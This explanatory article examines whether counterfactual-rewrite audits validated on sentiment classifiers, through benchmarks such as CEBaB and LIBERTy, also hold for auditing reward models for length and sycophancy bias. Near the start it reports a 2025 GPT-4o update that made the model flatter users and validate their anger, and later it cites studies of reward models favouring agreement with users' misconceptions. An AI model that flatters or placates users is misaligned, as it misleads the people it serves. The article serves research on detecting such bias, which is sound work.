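# Whether validating counterfactual rewrites on sentiment classifiers carries over to audits of reward models

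## What does a rewrite-based audit of a reward model measure, and what would validate it?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that should reflect how good people would find the response. Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a model that already writes fluent text learns which of its possible answers people prefer. Human graders cannot read every response produced during this training, so they judge a sample, usually by picking the better of two responses to the same prompt. The reward model learns to predict their choices and then scores the remaining responses.

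Most reward models are language models retrained to output a numerical score. They are usually trained with the 1952 Bradley–Terry model, which converts two scores into the probability that one response is preferred to the other. If R(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the predicted probability that a reader prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training raises the score of the response people chose relative to the one they rejected. The formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding ten points to every score for a prompt would not change the predictions, and a score of −3 on its own is neither good nor bad.

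A trained reward model is used to train a language model. The language model generates several responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Any trait that raises the score therefore becomes more common, whether or not it is wanted. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Tests before launch had generally looked good, but none of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy.

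It would therefore help to know, before training with a reward model, whether it rewards flattery or length. The common belief that reward models favour long answers is not a safe guide. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used a language model to lengthen correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of about 171 words to about 477, then checked how often five reward models still ranked them above wrong answers. An older model favoured the long versions, as expected. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, overcorrected and penalised length, sometimes enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

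Individual scores do not show what a reward model is responding to either. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which the public reward model FsfairX scored two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. A long answer that invents an "autumn hormone" scored −3.0312, slightly higher than a short, correct one at −3.0468. The paper attributes this to formatting, which is plausible. But the long answer also has bold type, several paragraphs and a cheerful opening exclamation, and one pair of scores is not enough to tell which of these made the difference.

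### Why average rewards mislead

The attribute is the property under study, and W is 1 for a response that has it and 0 for one that lacks it. The obvious audit is to label a set of responses for the attribute and subtract the average reward at W = 0 from the average at W = 1. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), which gave rewrite-based auditing of reward models its present form, calls this the naive method.

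Suppose a reward model gives every response 2 points, adds 4 if the answer is correct and subtracts 1 if it is long. An auditor who does not know this rule has eight responses, and the long ones happen to be correct more often than the short ones.

| Kind of response | Number | Reward | Reward if only the length changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Long, wrong | 1 | 1 | 2 |
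| Short, correct | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Short, wrong | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The long responses average 4 points and the short ones 3. The naive audit therefore estimates that length raises the score by one point, when by construction it lowers the score by one point. Correctness confounds the comparison because it is correlated with length in this sample and has its own effect on the score. A sample of eight million in the same proportions would give the same wrong answer with a very small margin of error.

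Real responses have similar confounds. Sycophancy and length tend to occur together, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which also cites evidence that part of the link between length and reward reflects better content. A naive audit of sycophancy will therefore partly measure the effect of length, and a naive audit of length will partly measure the effect of quality. For each prompt, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) samples 64 responses that agree with a user's misconception and 64 that correct it. It finds that public reward models score agreement higher on average on a significant share of prompts. This comparison removes differences between prompts, but the agreeing and correcting responses may still differ in other ways, such as tone or the amount of explanation.

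Estimates of how much this matters in practice also depend on rewrites. Reber and colleagues compared naive estimates for several leading reward models with their own rewrite-based ones, and found that the naive effects of length were much larger. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. If their rewrites are sound, many common beliefs about reward models need revising.

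### The effect an audit is after

What the auditor wants is the last column of the table. The standard way to define it uses potential outcomes. For a prompt X, imagine two responses, Y(1) with the attribute and Y(0) without it, identical in every other respect. The average treatment effect is the mean difference in their rewards:

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

Here E stands for the average over the population of prompts and responses that the audit is about. Two narrower versions restrict that population. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers only responses that had the attribute to begin with, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) only those that lacked it:

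ATT = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 1]

ATU = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 0]

In the invented example, all of these equal −1 because length lowers every answer's score by the same amount. If length instead lowered a correct answer's score by 2 points and didn't affect a wrong answer's, the ATT would be −1.5, since most of the long answers are correct, and the ATU would be −0.5. The ATE would stay at −1 because there are equal numbers of long and short answers. Which figure to report depends on the concern. The ATU matters most to someone who fears that training will teach a terse model to pad its answers. The ATT is the relevant figure if a model already rambles and the question is whether trimming its answers would reduce its reward.

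None of these averages can be computed directly, because the data contain only one response of each pair. A rewrite-based audit uses a language model, the rewriter, to write the other. The instruction can be simple. For length, Reber and colleagues asked for a longer or shorter version and told the rewriter to change nothing else. The original and its rewrite form a counterfactual pair, two texts that should differ only in the attribute. The auditor scores both with the reward model and averages the differences across pairs. Rewriting is also inexpensive. Reber and colleagues spent roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each.

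The rewrite instruction also defines the attribute. Asking for a "more helpful" response is a different intervention from asking for one that adds relevant information, and the two may have different effects. Length can also be defined in more than one way. *BiasReducer* (2026) has a language model flag verbosity only where repetition or filler makes a response substantially longer than the request warrants. A reward model could easily penalise that and still favour an extra paragraph of worked detail, so two audits of "length" can reach different results and both be correct.

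A rewrite is supposed to change one attribute and nothing else, but off-target changes, meaning changes to anything besides that attribute, are easy to find. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, audited reward models for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Their sample pair for length starts from a plain sentence saying that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version specifies aerobic exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol, and says that people "may experience" the benefits. This makes it more technical, more specific and more hedged as well as longer, and a reward model might respond to any of these differences.

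Suppose the invented reward model from earlier, with its flat one-point penalty for length, also gives 2 points for tidy formatting, which the original responses lack and the rewriter adds without being asked. A short, correct answer scores 6. Its lengthened version loses 1 point for length and gains 2 for formatting, so it scores 7. An audit of the short responses would then find that length adds a point. This is the same false conclusion that the naive method gave, but readers would be more likely to trust it because it came from a causal method.

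### From an effect to a verdict

Even a correctly measured effect is not necessarily a fault in the reward model, because people may like the attribute too, and a model of their preferences should then score it higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had three people judge each of a hundred pairs per attribute. Across all attributes and models, the reward model's choice differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. For list formatting the rate was only about 15%, because the reward models scored lists higher and the judges also preferred them.

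The audit's main measure, skew, is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the attribute scores higher, not an average treatment effect. If padding raised the reward by 0.1 in 60 pairs out of 100 and lowered it by 1 in the other 40, the skew would be 60% in favour of padding, but the mean effect would be −0.34. Both measures are legitimate, but a method that estimates one correctly may still get the other wrong.

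Rewrite-based measurements are now used to train models as well as to report on them. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. To check an explanation, a rewriter adds the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the reward rises after the addition and falls after the removal, the explanation becomes a positive example for further training. The trained explainer then guides the choice of data for correcting the reward model. Between 38% and 48% of its explanations passed both checks, depending on the models involved. A failure may mean that the explanation was false or that the rewrite changed something else. Because the checks determine the explainer's training examples, unintended changes that the rewriter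 tends to make can also affect the corrected reward model.

### Three claims under one word

People who call such a method validated may mean any of at least three claims, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for another.

One assumption is that the rewriter changes only the attribute. One could check this without a reward model, since it concerns only the texts, but it is hard to find something to check against. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal counterfactual as the answer that would have arisen had one attribute been different and every background factor stayed the same, calls generating it intractable, and uses a language model's approximation instead. Reber and colleagues concede that the quality of counterfactuals "has no ground truth" and that judging it is ultimately subjective, though they find it not too difficult in practice. Reading the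 rewrites will usually show whether the sentiment flipped, but it is much less reliable for noticing whether the rewriter also corrected the grammar or made the tone warmer.

A second claim is that the estimator, the arithmetic applied to the scores, recovers the true effect even though the rewrites are flawed. This can hold if the errors in the rewrites cancel. The double-rewrite estimator is designed to make them cancel by comparing each rewrite with a second rewrite that restores the original attribute value. Testing the claim requires a case where the true effect is known.

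The auditor needs to know that the verdict on a particular reward model is right, for example that flattery raises this model's score by about a given amount on prompts like these. Success with another model does not simply carry over, because Reber and colleagues define rewrite error as the reward of the actual rewrite minus the reward of the perfect one, which depends on both the rewriter and the reward model. If a rewriter corrects every typo, this introduces no error when the reward model's scores don't depend on spelling, but a large error when they depend on it heavily. A sentiment classifier, which labels a text as positive or negative, ought to ignore most of what a rewriter changes by accident, but a reward model learns from human judgments of overall quality, which nearly all of those changes could affect.

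But the evidence for clean rewrites and sound estimators comes mostly from reviews and classifiers. The best-known benchmark uses restaurant reviews that people edited by hand. According to *LIBERTy* (2026), many popular explanation methods often did no better on it than a naive matching baseline. Reber and colleagues ran one of their known-answer tests on a real reward model, but the texts were film reviews and the attribute was whether the review starts with a vowel. Three differences between the settings determine whether such results support a verdict about flattery in a chatbot's answers.

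- Output scale: a sentiment classifier returns a class or a probability between 0 and 1, while a reward model returns a number with no fixed zero and no ceiling.
- Text: the tests use reviews, which answer no question and which Reber and colleagues kept under 512 tokens (word fragments) in their classifier test, while an audit has to rewrite responses that may run much longer and must still answer the prompt afterwards.
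- Attribute: people can edit the sentiment of a review by hand, and can fairly assume that its length has almost no effect on a sentiment classifier, while for sycophancy or hedging in a long response an auditor usually has neither human edits nor an effect that is safe to assume.

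## How do human-edited restaurant reviews test explanations of a classifier?

*CEBaB* (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark; Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) uses restaurant reviews that paid workers edited to change one aspect of the visit and keep the rest the same. The difference between a classifier's outputs on the original and edited reviews serves as the reference for that aspect's causal effect. Any method that estimates this effect without the human edit, including a language model's rewrite, can then be scored on how close it comes to the reference.

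### Editing and checking the reviews

The collection began with 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. Each review has a label of positive, negative or unknown for each of four aspects (food, service, ambiance and noise), where unknown means the review expresses no opinion on that aspect. Crowdworkers had to edit a review to meet a given goal, such as making its opinion of the food negative or removing any opinion of the service, while keeping everything else constant. These edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts.

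Abraham and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an invented review, shorter than the real ones. Some of its versions are below.

| Review | Change from the original | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | none | 4 |
| Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | food, positive to negative | 2 |
| Excellent decor, but rude waiter. | food, positive to unknown | 3 |
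| Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | service, negative to positive | 5 |
| Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter, and noisy. | noise, unknown to negative | 3 |

Five workers then labelled every text for each aspect, and five rated it overall from one to five stars. A label counted if at least three of the five agreed on it. By that standard, 99% of the edits produced the intended label, and 88% of the texts had a majority star rating. Two texts form an edit pair if they come from the same original and differ in the label of only one aspect. Two edits can therefore also form a pair, as the terrible-lobster and no-lobster versions do.

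Because people supplied the stars, the pairs show how much each aspect matters to human readers. Changing the food from negative to positive raises the rating by 1.84 stars on average, compared with 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise. Abraham and colleagues also trained a five-star classifier from BERT, a small language model, using only one version of each review so that it could not learn the effects from edited pairs. Its predicted rating rose by 1.90, 1.42, 1.27 and 0.75 stars for the same four changes. They consider this well aligned with the human figures, and the order is the same, but the classifier's response to service is about 45% larger than people's. A correct audit of this classifier should still report 1.42 for service, because the human figure of 0.98 matters only for judging the classifier itself.

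Some edits change more than the intended aspect. In one published example, a worker had to add a negative comment about noise to a review that said only that this was a hotel restaurant. The edited version calls it extremely loud but no longer mentions the hotel, and the rating falls from 3 stars to 1. In another pair, meant to differ only in service, one version describes the ambiance as "quiet" and the other as "quite". Neither unintended change would show up in the aspect labels.

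Abraham and colleagues also have 176 cases in which two edits start from the same review and pursue the same goal. In most of these, the two majority ratings differ by at most one star, which they take as a sign that editing adds little random variation. That seems fair for averages over hundreds of pairs, but it is less reassuring for a single pair, because one star is more than the average effect of a restaurant's noise level on the rating.

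### From an edited pair to a score

The classifier, written N, returns a list of probabilities, one for each possible rating. If x is a review and x′ is its human-edited counterfactual, the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) is the difference between the two lists:

ICaCE(x, x′) = N(x′) − N(x)

This is an estimate because the crowdworker's text stands in for the ideal x′, the review that the same diner would have written about the same evening with a different waiter.

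An explanation method receives only x and the intended change, and returns its own estimate of the difference. The ICaCE error is the average distance between its estimates and the ICaCE values over all the edit pairs. Abraham and colleagues report it with three distances:

- L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists, so it reflects errors of both direction and size.
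- Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite, whatever their sizes.
- Norm difference is the gap between the lengths of the two lists and takes no account of direction.

In an invented example with three classes (negative, neutral, positive), the classifier gives the rude-waiter review probabilities of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and the friendly-waiter version (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). The ICaCE is (−0.2, 0, 0.2), with length √(0.04 + 0.04) ≈ 0.28. Here are the scores of two possible estimates.

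| Estimate | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 0, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| (0.2, 0, −0.2) | 0.57 | 2 | 0 |

The upper estimate has the right direction and half the right size. The lower one has the effect exactly backwards and still gets a perfect norm difference, so that distance means little on its own. If one method had produced both estimates, on two pairs with this same true effect, its ICaCE error would be 0.35 by L2, 1 by cosine and 0.07 by norm difference. (On a reward, which is a single number, cosine distance could register only whether the sign was right.)

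ICaCE error measures accuracy pair by pair, while an audit usually reports an average treatment effect, and the method with the lowest ICaCE error may not give the best estimate of that average. Suppose a friendlier waiter raises the probability of a positive rating by 0.2 in each of two reviews. A method that estimates 0 for one review and 0.4 for the other is wrong by 0.2 both times, but its average is correct. A method that estimates 0.15 for both has a much lower ICaCE error, but its average will stay too low however many reviews it processes. Abraham and colleagues chose the individual measure because they wanted to explain why a model gave a particular output. They did not score the methods on average effects.

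The error of an average can never exceed the average size of the individual errors, so a very small L2 error guarantees an accurate estimate of the average treatment effect. If the L2 error is large, the estimate may or may not be accurate.

### The matching baseline

Abraham and colleagues compared existing explanation methods with a deliberately simple baseline called Approx. To estimate the effect of better service on a review, Approx randomly picks another real review with positive service and the same values as the first on food, ambiance and noise. A separate model predicts these values. The estimated effect is the classifier's output on the match minus its output on the first review. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the lobster review, whose match praises the pizza, the service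 and a cozy atmosphere. The match has the required values on all four aspects, but nearly every word is different.

None of the other methods in the 2022 comparison rewrote any text. CONEXP is another name for the naive method, which takes a difference of group averages. S-Learner fits a simple regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect values, then changes one value. The remaining methods use the classifier's internal representation. TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to a direction in the representation that corresponds to the aspect, and ConceptSHAP divides credit for a prediction among the aspects. INLP and CausaLM try to erase the aspect from the representation, INLP by projecting it out and CausaLM by further training. The errors for the five-star BERT classifier were as follows (lower is better).

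| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching (Approx) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that most methods cannot beat a simple baseline. S-Learner beat it on L2 distance and INLP beat it very slightly on L2 and cosine, but no method beat it on all three distances. Abraham and colleagues note that the comparison is somewhat uneven. Matching and S-Learner use the direction of the change and predicted labels for all the aspects, whereas TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM use neither. INLP and CausaLM can estimate only the effect of removing an aspect, not of switching it from negative to positive.

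The baseline, matching, was not very accurate either. Its L2 error was 0.81, almost the same as TCAV's 0.82. TCAV's estimates had no correlation with the true direction and an error about as large as the effects themselves, as one would expect if they were all close to zero. By L2 distance, then, borrowing another diner's review was hardly better than predicting no effect, although matching was clearly better on direction and size separately.

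### Rewrites by a language model

Gat and colleagues used the benchmark in a way that resembles an audit of a reward model. They had a language model write the counterfactual, measured how much the classifier's output changed (a single-rewrite estimate), and compared that change with the one produced by the human edit.

The prompt tells the rewriter to change one aspect from its old value to its new one and to hold the confounding aspects fixed. Those aspects are chosen using a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. When the service changes, food, ambiance and noise should stay constant, but the star rating should not be held fixed because it depends on the service. If the prompt said to preserve the rating, the rewriter could compensate for a friendlier waiter by describing the lobster as worse.

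They tried three rewriters. Two used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), one with instructions alone and the other with three human edits as examples. The third was T5, a much smaller model that they trained on CEBaB's pairs of originals and human edits. They compared these with six matching baselines and their own matching method, which learns from ChatGPT's rewrites which real reviews make good substitutes. Matching is up to a thousand times faster than rewriting. The tests covered 24 changes (six for each aspect) and five classifiers, two of them chat versions of Llama 2 prompted to rate reviews. The table below shows some of the errors. Its last column gives the average error across all five classifiers and all three distances.

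| Method | L2, BERT | Cosine, BERT | Norm difference, BERT | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Gat and colleagues' matching method | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Matching (Approx) | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Random match | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

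Even without examples, rewriting had just over half the baseline's average error. Gat and colleagues therefore called rewriting models the state of the art among explanation methods that need no access to a classifier's internals. The result is dated, since the rewriters and classifiers have long been superseded. *LIBERTy* has also challenged their conclusion by reporting the opposite ranking on structural counterfactuals.

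Adding the human edits to the texts the matching method could choose from cut its average error from 0.52 to 0.09. A method that always picked the human edit would score zero, because the error measures how far the classifier's output on a method's text is from its output on the crowdworker's version. T5's narrow lead may partly come from having learned how these particular workers edit.

Gat and colleagues also found that several rewrites are better than one. Averaging the estimates from ten lowered the overall error of ChatGPT without examples from 0.32 to 0.29, and that of T5 from 0.28 to 0.24. Their explanation is that a rewrite yields the output of the perfect counterfactual plus an error ε:

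N(rewrite) = N(perfect counterfactual) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

If the errors average out to zero (E[ε] = 0), more rewrites give a more stable estimate. The paper also proves from the same definition that such methods are "order-faithful", meaning that on average they rank the effects of different changes correctly. The proof is sound, but it relies on E[ε] = 0, the assumption an auditor has most reason to doubt. If the rewriter habitually makes an off-target change, such as the unrequested tidy formatting in the earlier example, ten rewrites would repeat the same mistake ten times, and the estimate would look more precise without being more accurate.

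Gat and colleagues then built a second benchmark without human editors, in which the task is to classify a writer's stance from tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change. GPT-4 rewrote the tweets to suggest a different age, gender or job, and these rewrites served as the reference. ChatGPT's rewrites again came closest, with an average error of 0.39 against 0.59 for the best of the matching methods. Gat and colleagues note that a language model wrote the reference texts too. Since both models came from OpenAI, similarities between them could have inflated the agreement. For one of the two stance classifiers, the cosine distance was still 0.74 with a single rewrite, compared with 0.85 for a random match, so the rewrites gave only a weak indication of direction.

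### Human edits against sampled reviews

The quality of the counterfactuals also matters when a method learns from them. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to reproduce a classifier's output on a plain review and, when a marker such as "service becomes positive" is added, to predict what the classifier would output for the counterfactual. After training, the network can estimate the effect of such a change without anyone writing a new text.

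Wu and colleagues trained their network on two kinds of counterfactual. The first was CEBaB's human edits, which gave 19,684 pairs. For the second, they sampled real reviews with the required aspect values, much as the matching baseline does, and obtained 74,574 pairs. The human edits worked better, though there were far fewer of them. For the BERT classifier, the simpler version of the network had an L2 error of 0.45 after training on human edits and 0.63 after training on sampled reviews.

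They also used GPT-3 as a rewriter, with either sampled or human-written examples in its prompt. This comparison is closer to an audit. With the same rewriter and the same classifier, built on an LSTM (an older kind of neural network), GPT-3's L2 error was 0.76 with sampled examples and 0.49 with human-written ones. A sampled pair consists of two unrelated reviews that happen to agree on three aspects, so such examples presumably led GPT-3 to change the dish, the length and the tone as well.

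Wu and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation is limited by the quality of the counterfactuals used to produce it. Some of the gap may arise because the test also consists of human edits, so training on the same workers' style should help. But the style of a few hundred workers is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the sampled pairs differ in almost everything a review can contain.

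### What an auditor of a reward model has to do without

CEBaB provides positive controls, cases with a known nonzero effect, which are needed to expose a method that underestimates every effect. An estimator that always returned zero would pass any null test, but on CEBaB it would miss the 1.90 stars by which better food raises the BERT classifier's rating. Someone auditing a reward model for flattery in long answers usually has no known effect to compare an estimate against.

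The reviews also come with checks on the edits. The roughly 12,800 edits cost 25 cents each, or about $3,200 in total, not counting the labelling. The texts were short, and Abraham and colleagues capped the classifiers' input at 128 tokens. Removing the flattery from a full page of advice takes longer. It is also harder to judge whether such an edit worked, because five readers can easily agree that a waiter was rude but may not agree that an answer is sycophantic.

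CEBaB's list of other concepts is also fixed. An editor or rewriter changing the service has to preserve three named aspects, and the labels show whether those aspects stayed the same. Gat and colleagues put everything else about a review, including its style, syntax and length, into a background variable in their causal graph. They assume this variable is independent of the four aspects, in which case it adds noise to the matching estimates but no bias in a large sample. That assumption is reasonable for restaurant reviews but fails for a reward model, where length and style are often the attributes under audit and tend to occur with others, as length does with sycophancy.

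Even with a complete list, an auditor would still have to decide what to hold fixed. In a medical example by Gat and colleagues, a patient describes a bad cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, and GPT-4 has to rewrite the description with a milder cough. A severe cough can cause a sore throat, so the comparison measures the direct effect of the cough on a diagnosis model if the throat stays the same, and the total effect if the throat is allowed to improve too. When allowed to improve the throat, GPT-4 did so in only one of two rewrites. An auditor who asks for a longer answer must likewise decide whether to allow the extra detail that usually comes with it.

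## Does agreement with human edits show that a rewrite is causally right?

On the restaurant reviews, Gat and colleagues judged a rewrite by whether it changed the classifier's output in the same way a crowdworker's edit did. *LIBERTy*, a benchmark that researchers at the Technion in Israel released in January 2026, challenges this test. A crowdworker asked to make the waiter rude changes a few words and leaves the rest of the review alone. A language model does much the same, so the two texts are nearly alike, especially if the review is short. The classifier then gives them similar outputs, and the rewrite gets a low error. On this view, the low error mainly shows that language models edit the way people do, not that either text is the review the diner would have written after meeting a rude waiter.

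Nitay Calderon and Roi Reichart worked on both *LIBERTy* and the earlier paper whose conclusion it disputes. The main text of *LIBERTy* offers imitation only as a potential explanation for its results, but the appendix states outright that comparisons with human-written counterfactuals measure imitation of human editing, not causal effects.

Copying human edits does harm only if the edits are wrong, and they could be wrong if one aspect of a restaurant visit can influence another. Suppose a rude waiter spoils the evening, and the diner then writes less warmly about the lobster too. A crowdworker told to keep everything else constant would leave the praise of the lobster intact, as would a rewriter, and both would miss part of what the waiter caused. However, CEBaB's simple causal graph has no effects of one aspect on another among its four aspects, so it is reasonable to ask for edits that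 change one and leave the others alone.

The premise that people and language models both edit minimally does not hold in general. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had seven language models revise texts so that the models' own answers would change. On one dataset, successful revisions changed about 14% of the text for a Mistral model and about 61% for a smaller Llama model. The paper also cites user studies in which people made larger changes to misclassified images than algorithms did. Neither task included CEBaB's instruction to keep everything else constant, so the premise may well hold for the restaurant reviews, but *LIBERTy* does not measure how closely the rewrites resemble the human edits.

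### Counterfactuals from an explicit causal model

*LIBERTy* replaces the crowdworkers with structural counterfactuals. Each of its datasets starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute every variable from its causes and a random term. In the dataset of job applications, the variables include the applicant's gender, race, age group, education, work experience and overall quality. Education has four levels, from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and its equation is

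education = round(0.4 × (race + age group + gender) + ε)

with any result outside the range moved to the nearest level. Race, age group and gender enter as number codes. The random term ε stands for everything else that affected this applicant's schooling.

A woman (gender 0) whose race and age codes add up to 2 and whose ε is 0.4 has an education of round(1.2) = 1, a bachelor's degree. To find out what her application would have looked like if she had been a man, the program keeps ε at 0.4 and sets gender to 1. Education becomes round(1.6) = 2, a master's degree, and the program recalculates whatever depends on education, such as work experience. The equations need not describe the real labour market, because the benchmark compares an explanation with the behaviour of a particular classifier, and that comparison works even if the classifier has learned something false about the world.

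GPT-4o turns the values into text. It also receives a persona, with details such as a family anecdote, and a template, which is an outline that another model abstracted from a real personal statement. The program records both and reuses them for the counterfactual. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next word fragment. With random sampling, the second text would often tell a different story, and nobody could separate the effect of the applicant's gender from random variation.

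| Dataset | Type of text | What the classifier predicts | Average words | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview of a nurse by a personnel officer | No violence, verbal or physical | 351 | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 311 | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Applicant's quality, in three grades | 313 | 998 |

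These texts are much closer in length to a chatbot's answer than a restaurant review is. The benchmark covers five classifiers: DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model, which were trained on each task, and Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which were given only instructions.

Thirteen annotators checked a sample of the texts. They could find or infer 94.2% of the concept values that GPT-4o had to convey, though only 84.7% in the personal statements. They also rated how likely it was that the same person had written each counterfactual in a parallel world where the concept was different, averaging 4.44 out of 5. These results are good evidence that the texts are realistic, but weaker evidence that only the intended things changed, because a personal statement with an extra achievement would still seem plausible.

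### Measuring whether the order is right

Along with the error from CEBaB, *LIBERTy* reports a score for order-faithfulness. Gat and colleagues had introduced this as a yes-or-no condition. A method is order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the true average effect of that change is larger. A method that estimates 0.6 for a master's degree and 0.5 for volunteering satisfies the condition even if the true effects are 0.3 and 0.1, because the order is right.

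The new version expresses the condition as a percentage for individual texts. For two possible changes to the same text, it subtracts one change's true effect from the other's, does the same with the estimated effects, and checks whether the two differences have the same sign for each class. Here is an invented example for an applicant.

| | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
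| True effect of a master's degree | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| True effect of volunteering | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| True difference | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| Estimated effect of a master's degree | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Estimated effect of volunteering | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Estimated difference | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

The signs agree for two of the three classes, so the score for this pair of changes is 0.67. The benchmark averages these scores over all texts and pairs of changes. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing the signs at random would give about 0.5. If the model output a reward instead of three classes, the score would be the share of comparisons in which the method correctly identifies which of two changes raises the reward more.

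### The ranking reverses

*LIBERTy* uses Gemini 1.5 Pro, now several generations old, as its rewriter. It compares the rewriter with other methods, including the matching baseline from CEBaB (Approx) and four other ways of finding a similar real text. The most successful of these, fine-tuned matching, trains a DeBERTa model to predict the same label as the classifier, then looks for texts that this model represents similarly. The figures below are averages over the five classifiers and three datasets, and the error is again the average of the three distances used on CEBaB.

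| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on concept values (Approx) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an untuned DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |

On CEBaB, rewriting had just over half the error of the matching baseline, but here it does worse than every form of matching, and its order-faithfulness is no better than random guessing.

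Results vary widely around the average. Rewriting's error is 0.47 on the nurse interviews, 0.52 on the personal statements and 0.67 on the medical posts. For GPT-4o's judgments of personal statements, it has the lowest error of any method, 0.43 against 0.50 for fine-tuned matching, although its order-faithfulness is still slightly lower. By contrast, its order-faithfulness for Llama on the medical posts is 0.10, far below chance, probably because of ties. If two edits are too slight to change Llama's output, both estimated effects are zero, their difference has no sign, and the pair counts as a disagreement.

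Fine-tuned matching also has an advantage that most auditors would not have. It searches with a DeBERTa model trained on the label, and one of the classifiers under study is a DeBERTa model trained on the same label, so the two will usually represent the same texts as similar. For that classifier, fine-tuned matching has an error of only 0.16, which is 0.34 lower than rewriting's. For GPT-4o, a large general-purpose model, its error is 0.48, which is 0.10 lower than rewriting's 0.58. All the matching methods also average three retrieved texts for each estimate, and *LIBERTy* does not describe doing this for the rewrites.

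The global results are the closest to an audit's average. Each method ranks the concepts by the average size of their effects, ignoring direction, and is scored on the share of concept pairs it orders correctly. Rewriting ordered 77% of pairs correctly on the nurse interviews, 60% on the personal statements and 48% on the medical posts, while fine-tuned matching ordered 86%, 78% and 88% correctly. On the interviews, rewriting did about as well as the Approx baseline, and for GPT-4o it ordered 20 of the 21 pairs correctly, as did fine-tuned matching.

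The theorem by Gat and colleagues assumes that the rewriter's errors average out to zero. If they had done so on the medical posts, rewriting should have ordered nearly all the symptoms correctly in a large enough sample. It did no better than chance, so its errors, measured against these references, almost certainly did not average out.

### Total and direct effects

A method can also score badly because it produces a different kind of counterfactual from the one the benchmark uses. In the example above, switching the applicant's gender also gave her a master's degree, and the structural counterfactual includes both changes. A rewriter told to change only the gender would keep the bachelor's degree.

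Let c be the original value of a concept and c′ the new one, and let M(c) be the values that its consequences take when the concept is c. If f is the classifier's output, the total and direct effects (the same pair as for the cough and the sore throat) are:

Total effect = E[f(c′, M(c′)) − f(c, M(c))]

Direct effect = E[f(c′, M(c)) − f(c, M(c))]

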